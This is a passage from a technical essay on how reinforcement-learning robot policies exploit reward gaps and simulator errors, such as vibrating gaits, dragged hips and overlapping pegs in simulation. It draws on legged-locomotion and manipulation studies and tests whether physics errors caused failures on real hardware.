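E[max] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

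where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. For 3 settings this comes to 0.85, and for 10 it is 1.54, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. For 100 settings it is about 2.5, half of the expected range that Cook (2026) gives in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. If simulated top speeds scatter around the real ones by 0.1 m/s, the winner of 10 will look 0.15 m/s faster than it is, and the winner of 100 will look 0.25 m/s faster.

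Real differences between the candidates reduce the effect, because a better setting can score highest without a lucky error. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between neighbors is one standard deviation of the error, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations. When the gap is two, the score is too high by only 0.21, and the best candidate wins 92 percent of the time. The effect probably grows as tuning goes on, since the last few settings compared tend to be about equally good.

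The effect is also smaller when all candidates share the same error. If a simulator adds 0.3 m/s to every policy's speed, the ranking is still right even though every score is wrong. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects the choice. Excess friction in the simulator, for example, favors weights that produce hard braking.

The idealized case also understates the problem, because it assumes that each score is right on average before the engineer chooses. Each candidate has already been through training, which searched millions of steps for anything that raised the return, including simulator artifacts. The scores are therefore probably too high on average already, and the engineer's selection inflates the winner's score further. Retesting the winner in the same simulator with new random seeds removes the effect of ordinary luck but leaves the physics errors unchanged.

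A weight setting can also fit the training setup too closely. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative in the setup where it was designed but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups. In a small grid world, they found that changing the learning algorithm or its settings produced largely uncorrelated rankings of the same rewards. They then asked 30 experts to design a reward for the same kind of task, and 68 percent overfit it. They didn't vary the physics, but by their definition, weights that beat an alternative in one physics engine and lose to it across several would also count as overfit.

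### When a person is the judge

Engineers often choose weights by watching videos, which only partly matches the calculation. Someone who watches ten gaits and keeps the best-looking one is still taking a maximum, but the relevant error is the difference between how good a gait looks and how well it will work on the real robot.

But many engineers stop at the first gait that looks good enough. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice in another field, where all eight teams who explained their process had adjusted a weighted sum by hand until the learned policy was satisfactory. Stopping early doesn't avoid the bias. If the settings are equally good and only one in ten would look good enough by luck, the first one that does has an expected error of about 1.75 standard deviations, slightly more than for the best of ten.

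Successive reward settings aren't independent, because an engineer usually changes one weight at a time. The next policy therefore tends to resemble the last and may exploit the same physics error. Thirty rounds of small changes give fewer than thirty independent chances to find such an error. But an exploit that appears early can survive every later round without anyone comparing the gait that uses it with one that doesn't.

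Real tuning differs from the model mainly because people know something about physics. An engineer who sees a foot sink into the floor will reject the policy, even if it has the highest score in simulation. This helps only with errors people can see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared the benchmark's scores with ratings by two of its researchers, who watched videos of trained policies and judged whether the task was done. The correlation was 0.78 on a set of tabletop tasks, where anyone can see whether a drawer is open, but only 0.36 on tasks that assist a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. In one assistance task, a policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

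The correlations were low partly because some of the benchmark scores were bad. For example, a scripted humanoid that hopped while facing backward earned a high score for walking. But people also have trouble judging contact force and exact speed from a video, and contact artifacts change both. Selection by eye therefore probably removes the absurd exploits and keeps the ones that look like good walking.

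### When an exploit pays

Reward weights also determine whether a given artifact is worth using. Compare the best gait that uses it with the best gait that doesn't. The exploit has the higher return if

w_task Δr_task > Σ wᵢ Δcᵢ

Here Δr_task is the extra task reward and each Δcᵢ is the increase in one penalized quantity, such as squared torque. For a steady gait, comparing the amounts per step is enough.

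Take a robot that runs 0.2 m/s off its commanded speed, with a tracking term of weight 1 and the same bell-shaped curve as the Go1 reward. It earns exp(−0.2² / 0.25), or 0.85, per step. An artifact that lets it hold the exact speed is worth another 0.15. Suppose that using the artifact takes 5,000 extra units of squared torque, which is what twelve joints add when each goes from 10 to about 23 newton-metres. The two sides are equal at a torque weight of

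0.15 / 5,000 = 0.00003

At a torque-penalty weight of 0.00005, the penalty for the extra torque is 0.25 per step, and the exploit lowers net reward by 0.10. If an engineer reduces the weight to 0.00002, perhaps because the robot looks sluggish, the penalty falls to 0.10 and the exploit raises net reward by 0.05, without any change to the simulated physics.

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so raising the task weight has the same effect as lowering the torque weight. In the Go1 reward, tracking has a weight of 0.02 and torque 2×10⁻⁶, equivalent to a torque weight of 0.0001 when tracking has weight 1. That is more than three times the break-even value, so this particular exploit would not increase the total reward. It would if the tracking weight were four times larger.

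The outer search tends to settle on the side of the threshold where policies can use the artifact. Suppose an engineer tries ten torque weights between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and compares the policies by how closely they follow commands. The policies trained below 0.00003 can use the artifact and follow the commanded speed exactly, while the others miss it by 0.2 m/s. The engineer will pick a low weight, with no sign in the comparison that the improvement will vanish on the robot. An engineer who also compared torque might notice that the low-weight policies use more of it.

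Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an exploit, because training still has to find the behavior, and it may do so with one random seed but not another. A torque weight high enough to rule out the exploit would also rule out a physically valid gait that used 5,000 more units of torque to hold the same speed. And if the artifact supplies energy and so saves torque, as a badly integrated bounce can, a higher torque weight increases the exploit's advantage.

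### Gaps in the reward that need no physics error

The Mini Cheetah's crouch probably came from a gap in its reward, not from wrong physics. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports two more such cases in a simulated humanoid. The evidence is thin because Bora worked alone, trained with a single random seed and didn't use a real robot, but simple mathematics explains both results.

The bell-shaped tracking term, exp(−v²/σ²), is almost flat near its target, where the loss is about v²/σ². With σ = 0.5, a robot that should stand still but drifts at 0.05 m/s loses 1 percent of the tracking reward. At 0.2 m/s it loses 15 percent. If drifting also has a small benefit proportional to speed, for example because stepping slightly forward makes balance easier, then standing still is never optimal, because a proportional benefit exceeds a squared loss at low enough speeds. With a benefit of 0.4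 per m/s, the best drift is about 0.05 m/s, or three metres a minute.

Bora's policy crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. Bora then added a penalty proportional to speed, with a weight of 1.5, for those commands only. This penalty rises steadily from zero, unlike the bell curve, so it can outweigh a benefit that is also proportional to speed. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

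The second example is a joint left out of the reward. For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation because the penalty came from settings for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step. If no reward term covers a joint, any slight advantage in turning it one way will push it in that direction until something stops it, and here only the joint limit did.

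The problem with the twisted waist didn't show in the logs. The twisted policy earned a reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected one, and fell in 2.8 percent of episodes, compared with 5.3 percent. An engineer choosing by those two numbers would have kept the twisted waist. The rewards aren't strictly comparable if the correction changed the reward terms, and Bora also documents other reasons fall rates can mislead.

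Neither the drift nor the twist requires a physics error, so correcting the contact model would not remove them. But a gap in the reward can also allow a simulation artifact. For example, a loaded foot in MuJoCo creeps at about 5 millimetres per second, which would reduce this tracking reward by only a hundredth of a percent for a standing robot.

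## What does the exploitation look like in legged robots?

The behaviors that researchers have called exploits in legged robots, such as feet vibrating against the floor or a body dragging along it, are easy to spot on video. It is much harder to show that a physics error caused them. Zhou and colleagues could tell whether one caused their flying can because they repeated the same episode with one solver setting changed. The two best-known legged cases, from 2022 and 2024, include no such rerun, so their evidence is indirect. Shaking and stamping have since appeared on real humanoids too, where they often have a simpler explanation.

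### Moving by vibration (2022)

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared three rewards for the A1, a four-legged robot. The first depended only on how well the robot followed the commanded speed and turning rate. The second added 13 hand-weighted style terms from Rudin and colleagues, mostly penalties like those in the Go1 reward. The third replaced those 13 terms with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd.

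The learned reward comes from a second neural network, called a discriminator. Its input is a pair of successive body states and its output is a number D. Training pushes D toward 1 for the dog's motion and toward −1 for the simulated robot's. The policy then earns

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for motion that passes as the dog's, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest motion, so the policy can't keep relying on an imitation that worked earlier. The total reward weighted style at 0.65 and the task at 0.35. With this method, engineers don't have to anticipate every unwanted behavior and write a penalty for it, but they need recordings of a suitable animal and have to map its motion onto the robot's joints.

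All three policies followed speed commands well in simulation. They differed in their cost of transport, which is the mechanical power of the motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. Escontrela and colleagues counted only positive power, so a motor got no credit for braking. Each cell below gives the measured speed in m/s, then the cost of transport.

| Commanded speed | Task reward only | Hand-set style terms | Learned style |
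|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.42; 14.0 | 0.41; 1.5 | 0.36; 1.1 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.82; 8.0 | 0.88; 1.4 | 0.77; 0.9 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.22; 6.1 | 1.28; 1.4 | 1.11; 1.0 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.61; 5.2 | 1.67; 1.4 | 1.52; 1.1 |

The policy with only a task reward had the most accurate average speed at three of the four commands, but it moved by vibrating its legs rapidly with large torques and hitting the ground hard.

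Multiplying the cost of transport by the speed gives the power per newton of body weight. For the vibrating policy, this was 5.9 watts at the lowest speed and 8.3 at the highest. The robot went almost four times as fast on 1.4 times the power, so most of the power probably went into shaking the legs at every speed. With the hand-set terms, power rose from 0.6 to 2.4 watts per newton, roughly in proportion to speed. A 12 kg robot moving at 0.4 m/s would need about 690 watts to move by vibrating, compared with about 75 to walk.

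Escontrela and colleagues say the policy exploited inaccurate simulator dynamics. They considered it too violent to deploy and ran it only in simulation, so its failure on hardware is an inference, though the torques and motor speeds make that inference reasonable.

The comparison doesn't separate physics errors from other causes of the vibration. This reward had no penalty terms, so vibrating raised it whenever that improved tracking. Vibration can also move real objects, as when a phone buzzes across a table, so part of the gait might remain in a perfect simulator.

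The motors did far more work than in the other gaits, which makes it less likely that the contact solver was adding spurious energy, since that would have reduced the work they had to do. More plausible causes are simulated motors that deliver any torque instantly, or friction that the engine computes badly during rapid impacts.

 Rerunning the saved policy with a realistic motor model would test the first possibility.

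### Dragging a hip (2024)

The language-model rewards from Ma and colleagues allow a better comparison, because policies trained with each of the two rewards ran on the real robot. For the first reward, they prompted the language model only for a Go1 running forward at exactly 2 m/s. For the second, they added safety instructions, telling the model that the policy would run in the real world and asking for a steady, level torso about 0.34 metres high, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. Neither policy trained with domain randomization. Ma and colleagues used three random seeds and measured the robot's real speed on their five-metre track.

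| Safety instructions | Speed in simulation | Speed on the Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| Yes | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

The reward written without safety instructions was

r = exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ − 0.25 ‖ω‖

and the reward written with them was

r = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5 |h − 0.34|) · exp(−5 ‖g − g*‖) · L · exp(−0.1 ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖)

Here v is the forward speed, a is the action, ω is the body's rotation speed, and h is the torso's height. The vector g is the direction of gravity in the body's frame, and g* is its value when the torso is level. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

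The first formula doesn't depend on height, posture or contact with the floor. The rotation term comes closest, but it penalizes turning, and a body that leans on its hip at a constant angle isn't turning. The term may even have encouraged the dragging, because resting a hip on the floor is one way to steady a body. Reducing body rotation by 0.12 radians per second could gain the policy 0.03, as much as the speed term gains from going from 1.70 to 1.83 m/s.

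The second formula multiplies its terms, but its logarithm is an ordinary weighted sum:

ln r = −|v − 2| − 5 |h − 0.34| − 5 ‖g − g*‖ − 0.1 ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖

as long as no joint is past its limit. The extra 0.13 m/s is then worth only 2.6 centimetres of sinking. If dragging a hip lowers the torso by 10 centimetres and tilts it by 20 degrees, the robot keeps just 11 percent of the reward it would get at the same speed with a level torso at the right height. This formula doesn't mention the feet either. It keeps the hip off the floor through height and tilt, but a policy could still scuff its feet without losing any reward.

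To select among candidate rewards for this task, Ma and colleagues scored each one in simulation by exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25), summed over the run. At the average speeds above, the dragging policy scores about 0.89 per step and the other about 0.70. A search comparing both rewards would therefore have kept the one that produced the dragging policy, which fell over.

The lack of domain randomization alone can't explain the fall, since the other policy was also trained without it and still covered 4.17 metres on average. But the two policies had different gaits as well as different rewards, and a dragging gait may be more fragile. The robot also fell before it got close to 1.83 m/s, so the trial didn't test sliding at that speed.

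### Shaking in humanoids

Vibration has remained a problem in larger robots, and recent work mostly attributes it to the simulated motors. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100 kg humanoid, in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Simulators often let a motor change its torque instantly and without limit, and Shin and colleagues argue that policies learn to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't follow. Their baseline policy vibrated, while policies with a cap on how sharply the output could respond to the input were stable.

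These policies also trained with a learned style reward, so imitating natural motion doesn't fully prevent vibration. The control rate may be part of the reason. The A1's policy updated its joint targets 30 times a second, so it couldn't command a back-and-forth motion faster than 15 cycles a second. TOCABI's policy set torques directly, 250 times a second, which allows up to 125 cycles a second.

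Ideal motors would count as a physics artifact, but a vibrating robot doesn't prove that the policy gained anything from them. A policy that responds very strongly to its inputs also amplifies sensor noise, and may shake on hardware for that reason alone. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, reports a similar effect in the PD controller, which runs below the policy. With high ankle gains, sensor noise made the robot unstable when its foot touched the ground, and lowering the gains fixed it. Capping the policy's sensitivity should help under either explanation, so the cap's success doesn't show which one is right.

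The most informative measurements come from *SONIC-K1* (2026), which describes a policy that makes a small humanoid, K1, imitate recorded movements. The researchers compared an early version of the policy with one that had trained further, and recorded both performing a forward lunge on the real robot.

| Measurement | Early version | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation, no delay | 97.5% | 97.4% |
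| Position error in simulation, no delay | 15.4 mm | 17.1 mm |
| Leg jitter on the robot | 0.60° | 0.37° |
| Time at a torque limit on the robot | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Share of leg motion above 4 Hz on the robot | 29% | 10% |

The hardware figures come from a single run of each version, using a training checkpoint that matched the final policy in simulation. Even so, the version that shook more was slightly more accurate when simulated without delay, so an engineer choosing by that accuracy would have kept it.

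The two versions differed much more when the simulator included a 40-millisecond delay. Under a stricter success criterion, the early version had a success rate of 70.4 percent and the later one 89.4 percent. The early policy apparently depended on a fast response that the real robot may not provide. This resembles an exploit but could also be brittleness. The usual control, shifting the parameter in the opposite direction, is impossible here because a delay can't be less than zero.

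### Stamping and bouncing

A policy can land hard without exploiting a physics error if the reward doesn't penalize hard landings. In *TactileStep*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured landings on the Unitree G1 humanoid with pressure-sensing insoles and a sound meter on its lower leg. They compared an existing policy for rough terrain with one they trained to land softly. The soft-landing policy's reward penalized fast downward foot motion just before contact and large or sudden forces just after it. Each hardware figure below is an average of 20 samples, with the existing policy first. The energy figures are from simulation.

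| Terrain | Landing force, N | Peak noise, dB | Simulated energy, J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 201 → 191 | 91 → 67 | 645 → 834 |
| Slope | 255 → 202 | 83 → 70 | 786 → 996 |
| Stairs, up | 500 → 350 | 101 → 72 | 802 → 1,126 |
| Stairs, down | 359 → 344 | 97 → 67 | 887 → 1,233 |
| Platform, up | 695 → 356 | 110 → 83 | 867 → 940 |
| Platform, down | 609 → 405 | 91 → 76 | 1,005 → 1,033 |

In simulation, the stamping policy used less energy on every terrain and was usually a little faster. It succeeded in more than 99 percent of simulated trials, except when stepping down from a platform, where the rate was 92 percent. Someone tuning the weights by speed, energy and success on stairs would have had good reason to keep it.

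This doesn't look like a physics exploit, because the landings were hard both in simulation and on the real robot. The existing policy also worked on the real G1, and when Wang and colleagues compared its foot forces in simulation and on hardware as it walked down stairs, the ranges and trends were similar. The hard landings caused noise, vibration and probably wear, which a success rate doesn't measure.

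Force and noise didn't always fall together. When the robot went down stairs, the noise dropped by 30 decibels, but the measured landing force dropped by only 4 percent, which is within the spread of the samples. An engineer who checked only the force would have missed most of the improvement.

The policy doesn't necessarily need pressure sensors to land more softly. When Wang and colleagues removed the insole sensor readings from the policy's inputs but kept the new rewards, the force of stepping up onto a platform was 372 newtons, close to the 356 newtons with the readings. The readings made a larger difference to noise, which was 98 decibels without them and 83 with them.

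A robot can also step more softly and still do its task nearly as well. *Olaf* (2025) describes a walking robot based on an animated character. A reward for gentler foot impacts reduced its average sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run and largely preserved its tracking. In simulation, *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) found that leaving out the reward for foot height or the penalty for stumbling made another humanoid take faster steps, with spikes in the impact force.

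Bouncing feet are more likely to come from a contact error. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports one hardware test in which a policy failed because the humanoid BRUCE's foot bounced too much when it stepped. The bouncing was more common on hard concrete, and the researchers concluded that they should model the contact better. The dependence on the floor suggests that the simulated contact was wrong for concrete, but it doesn't show that the policy had earned extra reward from the error. A normal step that relies on the floor to absorb some of the impact would also bounce on concrete.

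### Failures that need no exploit

An ordinary, well-behaved gait can also fail on hardware if the joints don't do what the policy commands. Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, traced such a failure on the HRP-5P, a humanoid that weighs 105 kg. Its motors don't reliably produce the torque that the controller requests. Singh and colleagues suspect that the main cause is back-EMF, a voltage that a turning motor generates against its own supply. They imitated the loss in training with

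τ_applied = τ_requested − k q̇

where q̇ is the joint's speed and k varies randomly between 5 and 40. With k at 20, a joint turning at 2 radians per second loses 40 newton-metres.

Some policies could also read the motor currents, which indicate the torque the motors actually produce. The reward terms and weights stayed the same throughout.

| Training | Behavior on the HRP-5P |
|---|---|
| Exact torque, no current readings | Feet collide |
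| Exact torque, episode ends if the feet come too close | No collision, but unstable torque and audible joint noise |
| Torque loss, no current readings | Feet collide and the swinging leg moves too fast |
| Torque loss and current readings | Stable walking, including over obstacles 2 cm high |

In the second row, forcing a wider stance stopped the collisions but left the torque error, which then appeared as noise in the joints. In the third row, a more realistic simulator wasn't enough either, since the policy also needed a way to sense the error.

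These results can be explained without an exploit. If the hip delivers less torque than requested, the foot lands in the wrong place, even in a gait that gained nothing from exact torque. Singh and colleagues changed the simulator and then retrained, so they didn't measure how much the original policy's return depended on exact torque. Running that policy in simulation with the torque loss would measure this. A second run, with the same amount of torque added instead, would control for the policy being brittle to any torque error.

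Singh and colleagues also ran their policies in a second simulator, Choreonoid, and saw no major difference from MuJoCo. Testing in a second simulator helps little if it also applies the requested torque exactly.

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a six-legged robot called Saturn Lite. The first policy did well in Webots, a different simulator from the one used for training. With that policy, the real robot could walk backward but fell when it tried to walk forward.

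The missing effect was static friction in the joints, the resistance that a motor must overcome before the joint moves. Hu and colleagues measured 0.44 newton-metres of static friction in the lower-leg motors, about nine times as much as in the Go1's. The motors are waterproof, and removing their sealing rings reduced the friction by 70 percent. Although 0.44 newton-metres is only 1 percent of the motor's maximum torque, a PD controller applies little torque when a joint is close to its target. With a gain of 20, as on the Go1, that much friction could stop a joint 0.022 radians, or 1.3 degrees, short of its target.

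When Hu and colleagues added the measured friction to the simulator, the robot stayed still throughout training. Adding it gradually to a trained policy produced severe jitter on hardware. They succeeded when they varied the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value. The new policy walked steadily and climbed stairs on the real robot, although it jittered and jumped in Webots, a second simulator. Ranking the two policies by their behavior in Webots would have put them in the wrong order.

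This is good evidence that joint friction caused the failure, but not that the first policy exploited the lack of joint friction in simulation. The robot could have fallen while taking a normal step if every joint stopped slightly short of its target. Hu and colleagues don't report running the first policy in a simulator with the measured friction, which would show how much of its return depended on frictionless joints.

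That test is not always possible. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the humanoid Digit fell every time it was commanded to walk backward. The researchers had a method for adjusting a simulator until its motion matched hardware recordings, but they had no recordings of successful backward walking to match. The method found no settings that reproduced the fall. Without a simulator in which the policy fails, they had no corrected version to compare with the original, and the cause remains unknown.

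## What happens in manipulation, where simulated parts can overlap?

In manipulation, the reward usually depends on where an object is, such as whether a peg is in its hole or a cube is still in the hand. If simulated parts can overlap, the object can end up in the right place without the alignment or grip that the real task requires. A walking robot usually gains little by sinking a foot into the floor, because its reward depends mostly on how its body moves.

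### How overlap earns reward

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a robot arm in simulation to insert pegs 8 to 16 mm wide into sockets, with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. At every time step, the main reward term was

r = −10 log( Σ φ(xᵢ) / N )

Here the xᵢ are N = 1,000 points on the peg, and φ is a point's distance from the surface of an imaginary, fully inserted peg. Halving the average distance adds 6.9 to the reward at every step, while completing the insertion adds a one-time bonus of 10.

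The socket doesn't appear in this formula, so a peg that reaches its target through the socket wall gets the same reward as one that goes through the opening. A peg embedded in the wall can also pass the success test, which requires the peg's base to be within 3 mm of the bottom of the hole and a few marker points on the peg to be within 10 cm of their counterparts on the socket.

Even a small overlap makes peg insertion much easier. If a peg has 0.5 mm of clearance and the simulator lets it sink 1 mm into the wall on either side, its sideways play grows from 0.5 mm to 2.5 mm. A policy can then succeed in simulation with far less accurate alignment, but on the real robot the peg would hit the rim.

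Most simulators can't avoid small overlaps, especially when they run in real time, according to NVIDIA's *Transferring Industrial Robot Assembly Tasks from Simulation to Reality*. In that paper, Tang and colleagues used 120 physics steps a second. A peg moving at 10 cm/s covers about 0.8 mm in one step, which is more than the clearance between the peg and the hole, so it can be inside the wall before the solver starts to push it out.

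In grasping, overlap can stop an object from falling. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for robot hands with several fingers. One of the surveyed papers, *D-Grasp*, warns that starting from a grasp with the fingers deep inside the object can raise the success rate, because the object gets caught in the hand's mesh and can't drop. Abuelsamen also describes a simulated handover task with a reported success rate of 94 percent. That figure includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand.

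### Discarding and discounting episodes with overlap

Tang and colleagues changed how the policy learned from episodes with overlap. Their method, the simulation-aware policy update, samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds which of them lie inside the socket. The largest distance from such a point to the socket's surface is the penetration d. If d is more than 1 mm, the learning algorithm ignores the episode. Otherwise it multiplies the episode's return by

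1 − tanh(d / ε)

where ε sets how quickly the factor falls. The appendix to *IndustReal* names this scale but gives no value for it. A scale of 1 mm, the same as the cutoff, is a reasonable guess, since Abuelsamen reports that NVIDIA's released code reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. With that value, an episode with 0.2 mm of overlap keeps 80 percent of its return, and one with 0.8 mm keeps 34 percent.

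Shrinking the return when parts overlap discourages overlap only if the return is positive, because shrinking a negative return improves it. The formula above meets this condition when distances are in metres and their average is under 1 metre, because the logarithm is then negative. With a reward made mostly of penalty terms, the same method would encourage overlap.

The check may also miss some overlaps, because it runs only once per episode, on a single pose of the peg and socket. If that pose is the final one, a peg could pass through the socket wall, come to rest in the hole without overlapping the socket, and keep its full return.

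Tang and colleagues tested the method by training policies in four ways and running each in simulation with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They counted successes under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit.

| Use of penetration in training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | Below 40% |
| Discard episodes above 1 mm | Below 40% |
| Multiply returns by the factor | Below 40% |
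| Both | 84.9–87.6% |

The combined method's success rate hardly depended on the limit. At most 2.7 percentage points of that rate came from insertions with more than 0.5 mm of overlap.

Tang and colleagues don't explain why each half failed alone, but the reward formula suggests why the factor did. A peg that hovers above the hole at an average distance of 10 mm earns 46 per step. A peg that is almost fully inserted, at 1 mm, earns 69, but if it overlapped the socket by 2 mm on the way, the factor reduces this to 2.5. Early in training, when most contact is clumsy, the policy would learn to stay away from the socket. Adding the cutoff removes those episodes, so they no longer train the policy to avoid the socket.

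It is harder to say why the cutoff failed when used alone. The policy's success rate stayed below 40 percent even when every success counted. One would expect a higher rate, because the cutoff allows up to 1 mm of overlap without penalty and the policy could use that extra play to succeed. It may have lost too many episodes to learn well.

The policy trained without either half of the update scored badly both with no limit on overlap and with a strict one. If it had learned to exploit overlap, it should have scored well with no limit. Tang and colleagues are probably right that policies can exploit inaccurate collisions to gain reward, but their comparison mainly shows that the combined update made the task easier to learn. All four versions also used the new distance reward and a training schedule that varied the peg's starting height, so the update's effect without those is unknown.

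Tang and colleagues didn't test the update separately on hardware. The full system picked up parts in 98.8 percent of real trials, inserted them in 83.3 percent, and completed the whole sequence of picking, placing and inserting in 89.2 percent. On the real robot, they switched off only one new algorithm, a different one that adds each action to the arm's previous target instead of its current position, so that friction can't hold the arm short of its goal.

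A hardware comparison of the four policies would be hard to interpret because three of them rarely succeeded even in simulation. A fairer comparison would use two policies with similar success rates in simulation, one trained with the update and one without.

For pegs alone, the success rate was 88.6 percent in simulation and 76.7 percent on the robot, although the real trials used twice as much noise in the target position. Real pegs that entered the hole but didn't go all the way in had almost always wedged, or jammed at an angle between the walls. A simulator that tolerates overlap could make wedging rarer than it really is, because a tilted peg can sink slightly into both walls and keep moving. That might explain some of the difference, but so might incorrect friction, which Tang and colleagues suggest modelling more accurately.

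### Fitting contact to one real demonstration

The penetration check needs exact models of both parts. *ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a single recording of the real task. The robot has to put a 40 mm block through a 42 mm square hole, with 1 mm of clearance on each side when the block is centred.

A depth camera records one successful insertion, and vision software tracks points on the objects. In the simulator, small spheres represent the objects' surfaces. The method replays the recorded robot actions and shifts the spheres near each contact until the simulated objects move as the real ones did. It looks for

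C* = argmin_C Σₜ D(Vₜ, f(a₁…aₜ; C))

where C is the arrangement of spheres, Vₜ the observed cloud of points at time t, f the cloud that the simulator predicts from the actions so far, and D a measure of the distance between the two clouds. One more replay gives a list of which parts touch at each stage. That list defines the reward's task term:

r_reach = exp(−max dᵢ / σ)

dᵢ is the remaining distance for the i-th contact on the list, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Because the formula uses the largest distance, the policy gets little reward for making the easy contacts while neglecting a difficult one.

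Unlike Tang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues tested both parts of their method on the real robot, running each version from 20 starting positions. All versions used the same policy for picking up and aligning the block, so only the insertion differed.

| Contact shapes in simulation | Reward for insertion | Real insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the demonstration | Demonstrated contacts | 16 of 20 |
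| Fitted to the demonstration | Hand-designed | 10 of 20 |
| Not fitted | Demonstrated contacts | 4 of 20 |
| Not fitted | Hand-designed | 6 of 20 |

Fitting the shapes clearly helped the policy trained on demonstrated contacts, which went from 4 successes to 16. Without the fitting, the block often hit the rim, turned in the gripper and jammed. The evidence that the contact reward is better than the hand-designed one is weaker, because a gap at least as large as the one between 16 and 10 would occur about one time in ten if the two were equally good. With unfitted shapes, the contact reward did slightly worse than the hand-designed one, probably because the list of contacts was wrong.

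When Kim and colleagues replayed the demonstration in the fitted simulator, the block's average position error was 9.1 mm, down from 13.1 mm before fitting but still several times the clearance. They measured this on the same recording they had used for the fitting, so the error on a new insertion could be larger. They argue that what matters is how the block meets the hole, and in the last frame of the replay the block entered the hole with the fitted shapes but not with the original ones.

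This experiment comes closer than *IndustReal* to showing a physics exploit, because correcting the simulated contact improved the results on hardware. But Kim and colleagues retrained the policy after each correction. They already have both simulators, so they could test for an exploit with little extra work by taking the policy that succeeded 4 times in 20 and running it in both without retraining it.

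To save computing time, their method also deliberately allows some overlap. Of 512 spheres, only the 78 that touched something in the demonstration remain solid. The policy can push through the others, but it is penalized when it does, and the episode ends if the overlap becomes severe. Whether the policy avoids a shallow overlap therefore depends on the weight of that penalty.

Keeping every sphere solid made MuJoCo run out of memory for contacts when 512 or more simulated robots ran at once. MuJoCo dropped some contacts, and training diverged in all three runs.

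### How rarely anyone measures overlap in a grasp

For robot hands, Abuelsamen found almost no data on whether trained policies rely on overlap. Of 21 methods for turning an object in the hand, three include the quality of hand-object contact in the reward, and none includes penetration. No paper in the survey reports how far the hand sank into the object in the physics simulation its own policy ran in.

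Some papers take related measurements of penetration. *D-Grasp* reports zero penetration inside its simulator, which uses simplified shapes, and then measures a single frame again with detailed shapes. *DexTrack*, a method for copying recorded human hand motions, gives a formula for penetration but applies it only to the recordings. It presents the policy's tolerance of "severe hand-object penetrations" as a strength. A policy that copes with a bad recording may be robust, or it may be holding the object with its fingers inside the object, and a success rate doesn't show which.

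Policies that control two hands can also gain from overlap between the hands. Abuelsamen found no learned two-handed controller that measures or penalizes such overlap while it runs. The released code for *PianoMime*, a piano-playing system, has a setting that switches off collisions between the hands.

NVIDIA's released code for assembly tasks already computes the depth of overlap. Still, "no paper" is a strong claim for one person's survey. Abuelsamen's original search missed *D-Grasp*, one of the most relevant papers, which he added three weeks later, so others may be missing too.

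A measured overlap isn't always an error, because real fingertips deform. A rigid simulated finger that sinks slightly into an object may be standing in for soft skin. Abuelsamen notes that in *GRAB*, a set of recorded human grasps, the hand overlaps the object by 3.25 mm on average. A 1 mm limit makes sense for metal pegs, which barely deform, but it would reject many of those grasps.

Wrong friction can also make a simulated grasp hold too well. *ManipTrans*, another method for copying human hand motions, sets the friction coefficient above its real value to make up for the simulated skin not deforming. This is a reasonable shortcut because soft skin improves grip, but the higher coefficient applies to every contact, including those where soft skin would help little.

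Suppose that two fingers hold a 100-gram object from opposite sides. To support its weight of 0.98 newtons, each finger has to press with at least

f_n = 0.98 / (2μ)

That is 0.49 newtons if the coefficient μ is 1, and 0.98 newtons if it is 0.5. A torque penalty encourages a policy to press no harder than necessary. If the policy learns in simulation to press with 0.5 newtons at a coefficient of 1, the object will slip from a real hand with a coefficient of 0.5. Raising the torque weight would weaken the grip further. *ManipTrans* can't show how often this happens, because its hardware demonstration replays simulated motions and it reports no success rate for them.

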